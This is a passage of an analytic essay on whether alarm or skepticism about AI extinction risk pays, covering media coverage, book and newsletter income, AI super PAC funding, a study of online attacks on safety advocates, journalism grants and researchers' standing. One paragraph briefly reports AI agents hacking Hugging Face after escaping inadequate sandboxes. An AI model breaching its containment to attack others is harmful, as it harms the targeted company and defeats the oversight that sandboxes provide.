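A skeptic can only rebut a warning that someone else has already made. A year before Coxon resigned, Marcus reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestselling warning by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, for *The Times Literary Supplement*. Coxon didn't need a skeptic to respond to in the same way.

Alarm about catastrophic risk can increase skeptics' airtime even when it reduces their share of the coverage. Suppose newspapers go from 10 stories a week about extinction to 100, while the proportion that quote a skeptic falls from a half to a fifth. Skeptics would then be quoted in 20 stories a week instead of 5.

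The climate figures from McAllister and colleagues show a similar pattern. In 2012, 7 of the 90 relevant articles in their sample were balanced or openly contrarian. In 2019, a year of climate disasters and youth protests, 22 of 337 were. The share of such articles fell from about 8 percent to 6.5 percent, but their number more than tripled.

Skeptics can also get attention without a new warning to respond to. Balanced or contrarian articles peaked in that sample in 2010, at 34 of 187. Hackers had recently released emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia, and contrarians used them to attack the scientists. Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* found a large audience without depending on any particular scare. Those who raise the alarm sometimes rely on skeptics for material, as Alexander did when he answered people who called AI safety a corporate plot.

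The attention skeptics get depends partly on public alarm, probably more so for a writer who specializes in debunking than for someone already famous for something else. A debunker who calmed everyone down would lose a subject, as would a campaigner whose warnings led to a complete solution. This is no reason to think that any debunker wants the alarm to continue.

Marcus and Newport also gave warnings. Newport ended by calling for intervention against the leading AI companies. Marcus told PBS viewers that self-regulation was not enough, and *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) reported his prediction on October 5 that AI would lead to deaths. Producers who invited him as a critic of AI got a guest who doubted extinction but was not reassuring. Jensen Huang's dismissal of the danger also made the news, but he runs Nvidia, and an unknown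 researcher who thought AI was safe and needed no new rules might have found it much harder to get on television that month.

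## Who gets paid

A television appearance often pays little or nothing, but it can help the guest sell books, newsletter subscriptions and advice. Few skeptics or campaigners publish what they earn. Organizations have to disclose more, through tax returns and campaign filings, so it is easier to find out who funds a group than what an individual earns.

### Think tanks and skeptical books

In 2008, Peter Jacques, Riley Dunlap and Mark Freeman published a study of 141 English-language books from 1972 to 2005 that denied the seriousness of environmental problems. Most of the books appeared in the United States after 1992. The researchers counted a book as linked to a conservative think tank if a think tank had published it or its author was affiliated with one. *Disinformation as an obstructionist strategy in climate change mitigation* repeats their finding that 130 of the books, or 92 percent,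 had such a link. The researchers also found that 90 percent of the conservative think tanks that worked on environmental issues promoted skepticism.

In 2013, Dunlap and Jacques studied 108 books, published up to 2010, that denied climate change. They found that 72 percent were linked to conservative think tanks. The link was noticeably weaker among self-published books, which were becoming more common, and a growing share of the authors had no scientific training.

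Only 11 of the environmental books lacked a known link, compared with about 30 of the climate books. Some people evidently paid to publish their own books denying climate change, since self-published writers usually cover the cost themselves. A sponsor is less likely to have recruited these writers.

The first study concludes that environmental skeptics are "predominately agents" of the think tanks, a stronger claim than its counts can support. An affiliation might be a full-time salary or just a title on a website, and the researchers did not measure what anyone earned or establish whether an author's opinion or affiliation came first. Their own description of the think tanks suggests that the opinion came before the reward. The think tanks employed mostly economists, lawyers and policy analysts, so they were quick to form relationships with the few academic scientists who already agreed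 with them.

Neither study counted how many alarming books come from people with ties to environmental groups, which would also be needed to show that skeptical authors depend on sponsors more than alarmed ones do. Jacques and colleagues mention that established US environmental organizations kept gaining members and revenue even as American policy moved away from their goals. Alarm was bringing in money too, though for organizations and not necessarily for authors.

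### Three books about AI

Two of the best-known skeptical books about AI are *AI Snake Oil* (2024), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, and *The AI Con* (2025), by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna. Both are mostly about whether AI works as its sellers promise and what harm it already does, but each has a chapter rejecting the argument that AI might wipe out humanity. The obvious comparison is with Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

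The publishers do not appear to have announced what they paid for any of the three books or how many copies each has sold. Princeton University Press published *AI Snake Oil*, and large commercial publishers released the other two. University presses usually pay smaller advances, so Narayanan and Kapoor may well have received the least up front, but that would reflect their choice of publisher more than their view of extinction risk.

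*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached the *New York Times* bestseller list, which compares books by their sales in a single week rather than their total sales. Its authors had urged supporters to order it in advance, which tends to concentrate sales in the first week. Its success is some evidence that books warning of catastrophe sell, but one book by two people with a devoted following isn't enough to show that such books sell better than skeptical ones.

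Even a successful book may pay its authors less than readers imagine. Suppose a $30 hardcover earns royalties of 10 percent on the first 5,000 copies, 12.5 percent on the next 5,000 and 15 percent after that, which are common terms. If it sells 20,000 copies, the royalties come to

5,000 × $3 + 5,000 × $3.75 + 10,000 × $4.50 = $78,750

All three of these books have two authors, so after an agent's 15 percent, each coauthor would receive about $33,500 for perhaps two years of work. A large advance or foreign and audio editions could raise that amount. But for most authors, the talks and job offers that follow a book are probably worth more than the royalties, though Baldur Bjarnason seems to have missed out on them.

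### Ed Zitron's two businesses

Newsletters and podcasts can provide a steadier income than books. Ed Zitron is one of the most popular critics of the AI industry. Roush (2025), in *The growing Ed Zitron media empire*, quotes a *WIRED* profile reporting that Zitron's newsletter had more than 80,000 subscribers and his weekly podcast had reached Spotify's top 20 technology shows. He also had a book coming out, and other programs turned to him to discuss an AI bubble.

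But Zitron mainly doubts that AI is useful enough to make money. "I do not think this is a real industry," he wrote, in a passage Longreads reproduces from the profile. Someone who believes this will probably also find human extinction from AI far-fetched, although a pessimist might expect AI to fail commercially and still do terrible damage. Zitron's readers may subscribe because they enjoy seeing rich companies criticized, and have no opinion about extinction. His audience is therefore good evidence of demand for attacks on the AI industry, but weak evidence that writers can make money by dismissing catastrophic risk.

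The subscriber count is also a poor guide to income, because it includes people who read for free. For a newsletter that charges $70 a year, 80,000 subscribers would bring in $56,000 before fees if 1 percent paid and $560,000 if 10 percent did. Anyone comparing Zitron's income with that of a writer who warns of extinction would need the number of paying subscribers for both.

Zitron also runs a public relations firm whose clients are mostly technology companies, including some in AI. According to Longreads, he therefore makes part of his living by seeking attention for the kind of company he attacks. It is hard to tell whether criticizing AI helps or hurts him financially, because his readers reward it while some of his clients would presumably prefer praise. Anyone discounting his opinions because of his income would need to know which business earns him more and how many clients his writing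 attracts or drives away.

### Groups that oppose climate action

The most widely quoted figure for the income of climate skeptics comes from a 2014 paper by the sociologist Robert Brulle. He estimated that 91 US organizations opposed to climate action had a combined income of just over $900 million a year between 2003 and 2010. Some press reports presented this as conservative groups spending nearly $1 billion a year to fight climate action.

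Brulle's figure covers everything these organizations did. Many of them, such as the Heritage Foundation and the American Enterprise Institute, are large think tanks that also work on taxes, health care and defense. Their tax returns give their total income but don't break it down by subject. If the organizations devoted a tenth of their combined income to climate, they spent about $90 million a year on it, and if they devoted 30 percent, about $270 million. Brulle could trace about $64 million a year to particular foundations, roughly 7 percent of the total, and the organizations may have used much of that for other purposes.

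In *Climate Shift* (2011), the communication researcher Matthew Nisbet tried to isolate climate spending on both sides. He estimated that in 2009 conservative groups and industry associations spent about $259 million on climate and energy policy, while national environmental groups spent about $394 million. These figures allow a better comparison, but they rest on estimates of how each organization divided its budget. Different assumptions could change the size of the gap or even which side spent more.

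Comparing Brulle's $900 million with an environmental group's climate budget would be a mistake, because the $900 million is one side's entire income and the climate budget covers a single program.

### The two AI networks

Leading the Future is the AI industry's super PAC, a US political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it acts independently of candidates. It wants light regulation and a single national law that would override stricter state laws.

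Citation Needed's tracker page, *Leading the Future*, lists $80.8 million in donations to the fund and its affiliated committees, and $37.6 million in spending for or against candidates. Four people gave $75 million of the donations. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million together.

Other totals are much higher. Koltai puts the network's funding at $125 million, the same amount the group had said it raised by the end of 2025, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. By April 2026 the network had announced more than $140 million, as reported in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

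The lower total fits the reported spending and remaining cash better. Koltai reports that, shortly before the election, the main committee had paid out about $52 million. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Leading the Future had just over $20 million left afterward. These add up to a little over $72 million, close to the $75.1 million the tracker lists as raised by the main committee. However, the tracker also lists no remaining cash, which is hard to reconcile with Stan's report. The higher totals may include promised donations, or money for Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that does not have to disclose its donors.

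The main opposing group is Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards and funds three super PACs. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported on June 30 that the group said it had raised more than $80 million. Three weeks later, Anthropic (2026) announced a second donation of $20 million, bringing its total to $40 million. If the group's claim is right, it has raised more than $100 million. Anthropic bars the group from using either donation to influence elections. The filings Koltai examined show that Public First Action had passed only $24.3 million to its super PACs.

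Several of these amounts aren't comparable because they count different things. The table also includes two larger totals that combine opposing camps, one from Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) and the other from White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t* (2026).

| Amount | What it counts | Whose money |
|---|---|---|
| $37.6 million | Spending for or against candidates | Leading the Future's network |
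| $80.8 million | Disclosed donations | Leading the Future's network |
| More than $140 million | Donations announced by April 2026 | Leading the Future's network |
| More than $80 million | Donations announced by June 2026 | Public First Action |
| $24.3 million | Transfers to its super PACs | Public First Action |
| More than $180 million | Donations to political groups | AI companies, executives and investors on both sides |
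| $250 million | Super PAC spending | Both sides of the AI dispute, plus the cryptocurrency industry |

In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) described safety groups as "far behind industry fundraising". Leading the Future had $31.5 million in the bank at the end of June, while the safety-minded super PACs had about $2.5 million, a ratio of more than 12 to 1. But most of Public First Action's money was in the nonprofit rather than its super PACs. The ratio between what the two networks said they had raised was about 1.8 to 1.

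Neither announcement is an audited account, and both groups have a reason to appear well funded. White points out that much of the cryptocurrency industry's influence in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of its super PACs. Fear of an AI fund could likewise influence politicians before the fund has spent anything.

Spending on candidates is the best basis for comparison, because both networks have to report it under the same rules. Stan, using the same tracker, reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on House and Senate races in 2026. Subtracting Leading the Future's $37.6 million leaves about $41 million, most of it presumably from Public First's side. This is a rough calculation because the two figures come from different dates and smaller committees also spent money. Still, it suggests that the safety side spent roughly as much on candidates as its opponents did, or more, which is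 very different from what the July bank balances showed.

The safety side spent more on the most expensive contest, a Democratic primary in New York. Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who had co-written a state AI safety law, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive general election was $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican in South Carolina's Senate race, who lost in November.

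Most of the remaining money went to safer candidates. In the last week of October, Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. White reports that the cryptocurrency network Fairshake, on which Leading the Future modeled itself, won all 74 races in which it backed the favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Backing favorites can make a fund look powerful, so a high win rate is poor evidence that a politician gains votes by siding with an industry. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

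Losing elections may not stop the spending, though, because the sums are small compared with what AI companies are worth. Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter limits on political money, values OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each. If a new law lowered the value of one of them by 0.1 percent, its owners would lose about $1 billion, seven times the largest total that Leading the Future has announced. The same reasoning applies to a company that expects to gain from regulation.

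Very little of this money is income for contrarian skeptics. The super PACs spend most of their money on advertising, and the politicians they help may believe that AI is dangerous. Leading the Future's donors are paying to oppose certain remedies, and one of them, Brockman, helps run a company whose chief executive has endorsed a slower pace. Public First Action's donors are paying to promote safeguards, which people can support because of child safety or competition with China even if they don't expect extinction.

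### Posts attacking safety advocates

Social media is an obvious place to check whether AI companies are paying people to dismiss the danger. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) examines the criticism of AI safety advocates that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation in September. Tyler Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from X, and identified dozens of accounts that promoted the criticism. Johnston sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, and has funded much work on AI risk) a "doomer cult", or linking AI safety to the "woke left". All nine became much more common immediately after Coxon resigned.

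Johnston concludes that much of the criticism came from an overlapping group of accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and its political operatives. The group includes accounts connected to Leading the Future and to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Many of these accounts accused safety advocates of running a paid influence campaign, and Johnston replies that the accusation applies equally to the accounts making it.

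The analysis shows that people with a financial or political interest in light regulation actively attacked safety advocates. It cannot show what share of the critics had such an interest, because Johnston selected accounts that had promoted the attacks. Professional advocates also tend to post more than other people. Suppose 1,000 people criticize AI safety, 30 of whom work for the industry and post 100 times each, while the other 970 post three times each. Those 30 make up 3 percent of the critics but write 51 percent of the posts. A researcher who starts with the busiest accounts could easily conclude that the industry created the backlash, even though nearly all the critics had no connection to the industry.

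Johnston acknowledges that some heavy posters had no known ties to the industry, and that a few on the left dismiss safety fears as industry hype. The timing is also ambiguous, since a sudden increase in posts after Coxon's resignation could come from a coordinated campaign or from thousands of people reacting separately to the biggest AI story of the month.

One of the nine lines of attack is the argument that existing liability law can take the place of new regulation, an ordinary policy position that someone can hold without attacking anybody or denying any danger. Counting it as an attack makes the backlash look larger and more uniform than it may have been. Having a tie to the industry is also not the same as being paid for a post, and the opinion may have come before the tie.

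Johnston also has financial ties to the debate. Manifund's *Tyler Johnston* lists him as the founder of The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. Its fundraising profile, *The Midas Project*, says it takes no direct contributions from those companies or their leaders. But it received $31,000 in 2024 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, with Jaan Tallinn as the source, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to The Midas Project*. Tallinn is one of the billionaires Nirit Weiss-Blatt named as main funders of warnings about AI.

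The grant is small and doesn't make Johnston's findings wrong. Readers can check that an account belongs to an investor or a political fund. But because of the grant, if someone used Johnston's method to map financial ties starting from the accounts that promoted Coxon's warning, the map might well include Johnston.

### Grants for reporting on AI

People who think alarm pays more than skepticism can point to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which gives grants to reporters who cover AI. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile and openly partisan article, cites the center's own accounts as showing an average grant of more than $7,600 per story, with some as high as $20,000. Tarbell also pays the salaries of fellows who work for up to two years at news organizations such as NBC News, Bloomberg and *The Guardian*. A significant part of its money comes from Coefficient Giving,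 formerly Open Philanthropy, which distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

The average grant, about $7,600, is a lot of money for a freelance writer. At $1 a word, a 3,000-word article would earn $3,000, so the grant would more than triple the writer's income from the story. But some of it may have to cover travel, records and months of research, so it isn't directly comparable with a fee. It also isn't comparable with a newsletter's yearly revenue or a super PAC's budget. Still, the grants suggest that journalism is a cheap way to influence debate. A hundred average grants would cost about $760,000, less than a tenth of what Leading the Future spent against Bores.

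The Dossier calls the program an influence operation. It also reports Tarbell's reply that its donors have no involvement in the journalism, that independent judges score the applications, and that its staff neither see nor shape stories before publication. Each funded article includes a disclosure of the grant. The Dossier admits that it has no memo in which anyone tells reporters what to write.

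Its better argument is that Tarbell doesn't need to edit stories if it can choose which ones to fund. When the judges disagree, Tarbell's staff make the final decision. Such selection by reward could work even if every reporter is honest. The same argument applies to a conservative think tank choosing which climate book to publish.

It is much less clear whether this has made the coverage more alarming. The Dossier complains that the selection criteria steer applicants toward broken safety pledges, "dangerous capabilities" and corporate misconduct. Of these, only "dangerous capabilities" has much to do with catastrophe, and a story about corporate misconduct might appeal to Zitron's readers as much as to Yudkowsky's. The Dossier does not test its complaint by comparing the stories Tarbell funded with the pitches it rejected, or with what the same reporters wrote before their grants. It also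 does not say how many funded stories concern extinction.

Tarbell's disclosure line names the center but not Moskovitz, so readers learn only part of where the money comes from. They learn even less about who funds Build American AI or Public First Action, neither of which publishes a donor list.

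## Standing among machine-learning researchers

Colleagues decide which researchers get hired, cited and invited to speak, so their respect can matter to a scientist as much as money or fame. In the 2010s, a machine-learning researcher who dismissed AI catastrophe fitted in, while one who worried about it risked ridicule. Dismissing it probably protected a researcher's standing more than it raised it, because most of the field seems to have shared that view and nobody could stand out by repeating it. Since 2023, highly respected researchers have been on both sides.

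### Why talk of human-level AI became disreputable

The first AI researchers made grand predictions that soon failed, and critics were attacking them by 1965. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning report on the field, and the British Science Research Council sharply cut its support for AI. Enthusiasm returned in the 1980s and collapsed again at the end of the decade. Researchers call these slumps AI winters. Many who lived through one turned to narrow AI, meaning systems that do a single task, and became wary of anyone who talked about machines as intelligent as people.

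This history hurt the credibility of warnings about superintelligence, even though they weren't meant to promote AI. Someone who says AI might overpower humanity is also predicting that AI will become extremely capable, and predictions like that had embarrassed the field. In 2009 a panel of the AAAI, a scientific society for AI researchers, considered AI's long-term future. Yampolskiy quotes its report, which describes "overall skepticism" about machines rapidly redesigning themselves and about people losing control of them on a large scale.

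Baum infers that failed predictions led some academics to play down superintelligence to protect their field's reputation and funding, although those failures also gave them an honest reason to doubt it.

The boom that began around 2012 is a rough test of whether researchers dismissed the danger mainly to protect their grants. If they did, they should have become less dismissive once money was plentiful. Baum himself thought the motive was weaker by 2018, when AI researchers had no trouble finding work, except perhaps among those old enough to remember an AI winter. Yet worried researchers describe plenty of ridicule in the boom years. Either the dismissiveness outlasted its financial cause or money was never the main reason for it.

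The most direct evidence for the financial motive is still Yampolskiy's report that some senior researchers worried about how a paper on malicious AI would affect the field's funding. He doesn't name them or say how many there were.

### What worried researchers remember

David Krueger began a master's degree in machine learning at the University of Montreal in 2013, already worried that AI could cause human extinction. He describes what followed in his 2026 memoir, *Diary of a doomer*. He thought the experts might have good reasons not to worry, might be looking forward to AI replacing humanity, or might never have considered the question. He found that most of them had never really considered it. When a labmate asked over drinks what would happen once AI became superhuman, Krueger said he thought it would "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy.

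The arguments became more serious after Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Yoshua Bengio, one of Krueger's supervisors, blamed the worry on people reading too much science fiction. He played down the danger on Radio Canada and sent the interview to his research group's mailing list. Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists. The thread grew to 66 replies, including 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. Krueger says almost everyone he talked to about the risk at the time openly mocked him or called him crazy or a fearmonger.

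Krueger went further when he told Canadian members of Parliament that for most of his time in the field extinction was a "taboo topic", and that researchers "feared for their careers if they talked about it". He gave no example of anyone who had lost a job or a grant. He also said that when he entered the field nobody was really thinking about the risk, which would explain the silence even if nobody was afraid.

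Krueger's own career is mixed evidence. As a student, he contradicted his supervisor in front of the whole research group, and he is now a professor at the same university. His supervisor also took him seriously enough to write him 11 replies. But people who left the field because of ridicule, or who never dared to speak, are much less likely to write memoirs about it.

Bengio has since become one of the most prominent people warning about AI, and his account of his earlier attitude hardly mentions colleagues' opinions. In his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls reading a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book about losing control of AI. He followed the argument but went on feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way". When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures, but within a month or two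 it had impressed him. He had thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and he now estimated 5 to 20 years, with 90 percent confidence.

He thinks self-image helps explain why researchers resist such conclusions. Most people want to believe their work does good, so they find it painful to consider that it might be destructive, and they take comfort in reassuring arguments. If he is right, researchers do get a reward for dismissing the danger, but it comes from themselves. He also says such biases could affect people on both sides, including him. Much of his own case may have a simpler explanation, which is that he began to worry when he stopped thinking human-level AI was far away.

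Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher who works on safety, provides better evidence that the field's attitude affected what people were willing to say. In 2021 he and three colleagues published *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a paper for academic readers. Hendrycks later explained that many of them would not have welcomed a thorough treatment of existential risk. Worried researchers seem to have presented their work in terms their colleagues would accept. This is a form of shift by reward in which people change what they say but keep their beliefs.

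Nicholas Carlini, one of the paper's coauthors, had a more receptive audience four years later, when he gave a keynote at the Conference on Language Models in October 2025. He asked the researchers there whether anyone should be building language models, given the harm they already do and what they might eventually lead to. He later published a longer version of the talk, *Are large language models worth it?* (Carlini, 2025). A keynote is a mark of standing, so the invitation suggests that the subject had become more respectable, but it is only one invitation, and Carlini was already well known for his work on the security of machine-learning systems.

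Nearly all these witnesses hold the alarmed view. People who think they were right before everyone else may remember their opponents as more hostile and less thoughtful than they were. It helps that Krueger and Bengio agree about Bengio's old opinion, since they were on opposite sides at the time. (They are on good terms now, and Bengio's essay thanks Krueger.)

Some evidence of ridicule comes from published writing rather than memory. Yampolskiy collected phrases that skeptics had published about people who worry about AI, including "crypto-religious", "Terminator-like fantasies" and "AI weenies". But several of the harshest came from a web developer, so they are weak evidence of standing among machine-learning researchers.

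Michael I. Jordan, a prominent skeptic, pioneer of machine learning and emeritus professor at Berkeley, gave a very different account in an October 2026 interview with the newspaper *Libération*, published in English as *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026). The interviewer asked whether Jacob Coxon's fears reflected a real concern among young researchers. "Not among researchers," Jordan said. He attributed the fears to young employees of AI companies, many of whom, he said, come from the humanities and do no real engineering. He accused those who resign of knowing that it will attract attention and make them feel virtuous. He offered no evidence about anyone's motives, but his claim that researchers aren't worried can be checked against surveys.

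### What researchers tell surveys

Many researchers say they are worried, at least in surveys. Scott Alexander cites a 2024 survey by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, in which more than half of the researchers put the risk of extinction or a comparable disaster at 10 percent or more.

Researchers had this worry before ChatGPT. In the group's mid-2022 survey, 48 percent of respondents put the chance of an "extremely bad" long-term outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 percent or more. Only about 17 percent of the people invited took part, and worried researchers may have been more willing to answer. If they were twice as likely to respond as their colleagues, the true share would have been about 32 percent, which is still too high for Jordan to be right.

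These surveys are harder to compare with each other. Severin Field, who ran a separate survey, reports that roughly 40 percent of respondents in another AI Impacts round put the chance above 10 percent. Many people answer exactly 10 percent, so a count of "more than 10" can be quite different from a count of "at least 10".

Field's own survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, was much smaller but asked more about what people believe. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. The table gives the share of all respondents who agreed with each statement and each group's average answer on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

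| Statement | Agreed | Academics | Industry | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77 percent | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43 percent | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| AI better than the best human scientists is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42 percent | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
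| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17 percent | 2.29 | 1.86 | 2.14 |

Of the respondents, 77 percent agreed that researchers should be concerned and 43 percent agreed that people overstate the danger, so at least 20 percent must have agreed with both. This combination of views seems to be fairly common among researchers. The paper's summary gives the first figure as 78 percent, which does not mean that 78 percent of experts are alarmed. Field acknowledges that people interested in safety may have been more likely to respond.

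The least worried respondents tended to know the least about AI safety. Among all respondents, 63 percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the term, as had 70 percent of academics. It is the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Field suggests that some skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

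This is possible, but the evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing the term and rejecting the claim that people overstate the risks was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. About one respondent in eleven was a safety researcher. They know the term because of their jobs and are far more worried than the other respondents, so they alone could account for much of the correlation.

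Causation could also run the other way, since people rarely study a danger they find implausible. Few people who reject astrology could define its technical terms, and learning them would not make astrology true. Field also had each respondent read a short passage, in most cases a warning about technology, and their opinions barely changed. One passage can teach only a little, but if ignorance were the main obstacle, one might expect some of the arguments to have persuaded people.

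The figures on familiarity are better evidence about standing than about who is right. Most of these academics had succeeded in machine learning without knowing the basic vocabulary of AI safety. Their colleagues evidently didn't require them to have an informed opinion on extinction, or perhaps any opinion.

### Private worry and public silence

If so many researchers thought in 2022 that AI had a substantial chance of ending in disaster, it is odd that so few said so. Hendrycks hand-counted the papers at NeurIPS 2021 and classed only about 2 percent as related to any kind of safety.

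Some AI safety advocates think worried researchers kept quiet because the subject sounded like science fiction and because colleagues might take a warning as an attack on the field. Such a penalty for speaking up can sustain itself. If half the researchers in a department are worried but mention it in only 1 conversation in 50, while the other half dismiss the danger in 1 conversation in 5, only about 9 percent of the opinions a new student hears on the subject will be worried ones. The student will probably conclude that worry is eccentric and keep quiet too.

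But people also stay silent about things that don't interest them. Krueger was mocked for a few years, but by about 2016, researchers he met at conferences would politely say his work sounded cool. If he asked whether they were worried that AI might kill everyone, they said not really, and that they mostly thought about their own research. People who were afraid of the topic might also have changed the subject, but this sounds more like indifference.

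The small number of safety papers is also weak evidence about how worried researchers are. Students usually work on whatever their advisers have grants for, and a cardiologist can be seriously worried about nuclear war without publishing anything on it. Survey answers are hard to interpret too, because a researcher who has never considered the question must still write down a number, and "10 percent" may mean "I don't know, but I can't rule it out".

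The order in which researchers spoke out can help show whether the others were quiet from fear or indifference. If a penalty kept people quiet, those with the least to lose should have spoken first, and to some extent they did. Geoffrey Hinton was 75 and had won his field's top honors when he left Google in 2023. Krueger then started a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and hundreds of researchers signed it, including Hinton and Bengio. Signing a short statement alongside famous people is much safer than speaking alone, so if researchers had been holding back, one would expect many to sign at once.

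One would also expect it from people who changed their minds just after seeing ChatGPT, as Bengio says he did. He describes having failed to take the worry seriously rather than having hidden it. Famous researchers might also speak first because reporters call them first.

Indifference probably explains most of the silence, since even Krueger found that few of his colleagues had thought about the question. Fear of ridicule better explains the caution of the few who had thought about it, such as Hendrycks and his coauthors. A survey could test this by asking researchers whether they had ever avoided expressing a view on extinction at work, whether worried or skeptical. Field asked researchers what they believed and knew, but not whether they had withheld their views.

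### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun are natural to compare because they shared the 2018 Turing Award for the same line of research. As Krueger remembers it, all three played down the danger in the mid-2010s. In April 2023, Krueger (2023) was still asking in *Facing AI extinction* why many researchers did so. Hinton and Bengio publicly changed their positions that year, but LeCun did not. By October 2026, he was the only one of the three who was not deeply concerned, according to Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

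LeCun told Forlini that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun said the agents were doing what people had asked them to, and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained them. He called Dario Amodei of Anthropic "completely deluded" and said that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push". Eleven days after the interview appeared, he told an audience in Seoul that an AI takeover was science fiction and opposed slowing development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

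LeCun's eminence came from his research and was secure before the three men disagreed in public, so none of this explains it. His case shows at most that a researcher with a Turing Award can dismiss the risk of extinction and still draw an audience. Hinton's case shows much the same for a researcher who raises the alarm. He won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, a year after he began warning the public, but the prize was for work he had done decades earlier, and machine-learning researchers don't award it.

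LeCun also has a company to promote. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he left Meta to found AMI Labs because he considers large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, a dead end. He wants to build "world models", which learn how their surroundings behave and predict what will happen next. The company develops them for industry, according to *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026). In June he was raising $1 billion for the project (Constantin, 2026, *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*).

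LeCun's low opinion of language models suits his business, because an investor who expected them to become superintelligent within a few years would have little reason to fund an alternative. But he was dismissing the danger long before he founded AMI Labs. If money has had any effect, investors are more likely to have chosen a scientist who already held a convenient view than to have changed his mind. Their funding lets him hire people and pursue his own research, but it isn't the same as standing in the field.

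Whatever LeCun's motives, the success of his new company, AMI Labs, would weaken his argument. He said in Seoul that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity and that, outside mathematics and software, it mostly reproduces what people already know. AMI Labs exists to overcome such limits. If it succeeds, he will have to rely on his other claims, that AI will improve gradually and that, with proper safety standards, developing it is safer than building jet aircraft.

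Jordan's view that superintelligence is a science-fiction term also seems not to have harmed his career. At 70 he heads a new research chair at Inria, the French national computing institute. But like LeCun, he had made his reputation long before.

The two camps disagree about whose respect is worth having. Jordan gives little weight to Hinton's warnings, partly because Hinton has never created a company that offers real services to real people. Yampolskiy, in the other camp, calls eminent skeptics the "wrong experts" because knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone an expert on its safety. Knowing about cement, he argues, doesn't qualify someone to decide where a building's emergency exits should go. A researcher who joins either camp can therefore gain standing with some colleagues and lose it with others.

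### Citations, awards and hiring

Nobody appears to have measured whether researchers who dismiss AI catastrophe get more citations, awards or jobs than those who warn about it. Raw totals wouldn't show this. Krueger calls Bengio the most cited scientist of all time, for example, but Bengio was famous for his technical papers well before he changed his mind about AI risk.

A better study would pair researchers who had similar records in 2022, one of whom later signed the extinction statement while the other publicly rejected it, and follow their careers. The results would still be hard to interpret, because AI safety has grown quickly since 2022 and newcomers to a growing field cite the people already in it. A worried researcher who moved into AI safety might gain citations without gaining respect from colleagues in their old field.

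Machine-learning researchers publish mostly at conferences, whose decisions affect careers but are very noisy. In 2014 the organizers of NeurIPS gave a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, and each committee rejected 57 percent of the papers that the other accepted. If mentioning extinction lowered a paper's chance of acceptance from 25 to 20 percent, a study would need roughly 1,100 papers of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and a researcher who submits five papers a year would never notice it.

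Reviewers at these conferences don't usually see the authors' names, so they can penalize a paper for its subject but not for what its authors have told newspapers. Hiring committees and the people who choose keynote speakers do know the names, so they are the most likely to reward or penalize researchers for their public opinions about extinction. But universities rarely disclose whom they turned down, or why.

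## How climate and pandemic dissenters fared inside and outside their professions

Several well-known dissenters on climate and COVID-19 have described what they lost by speaking out, and some of what they gained is public, so their gains outside their fields can be compared with their losses inside them. The famous cases probably make dissent look more rewarding than it usually is, because people who lose their standing and gain nothing seldom become famous.

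### Judith Curry

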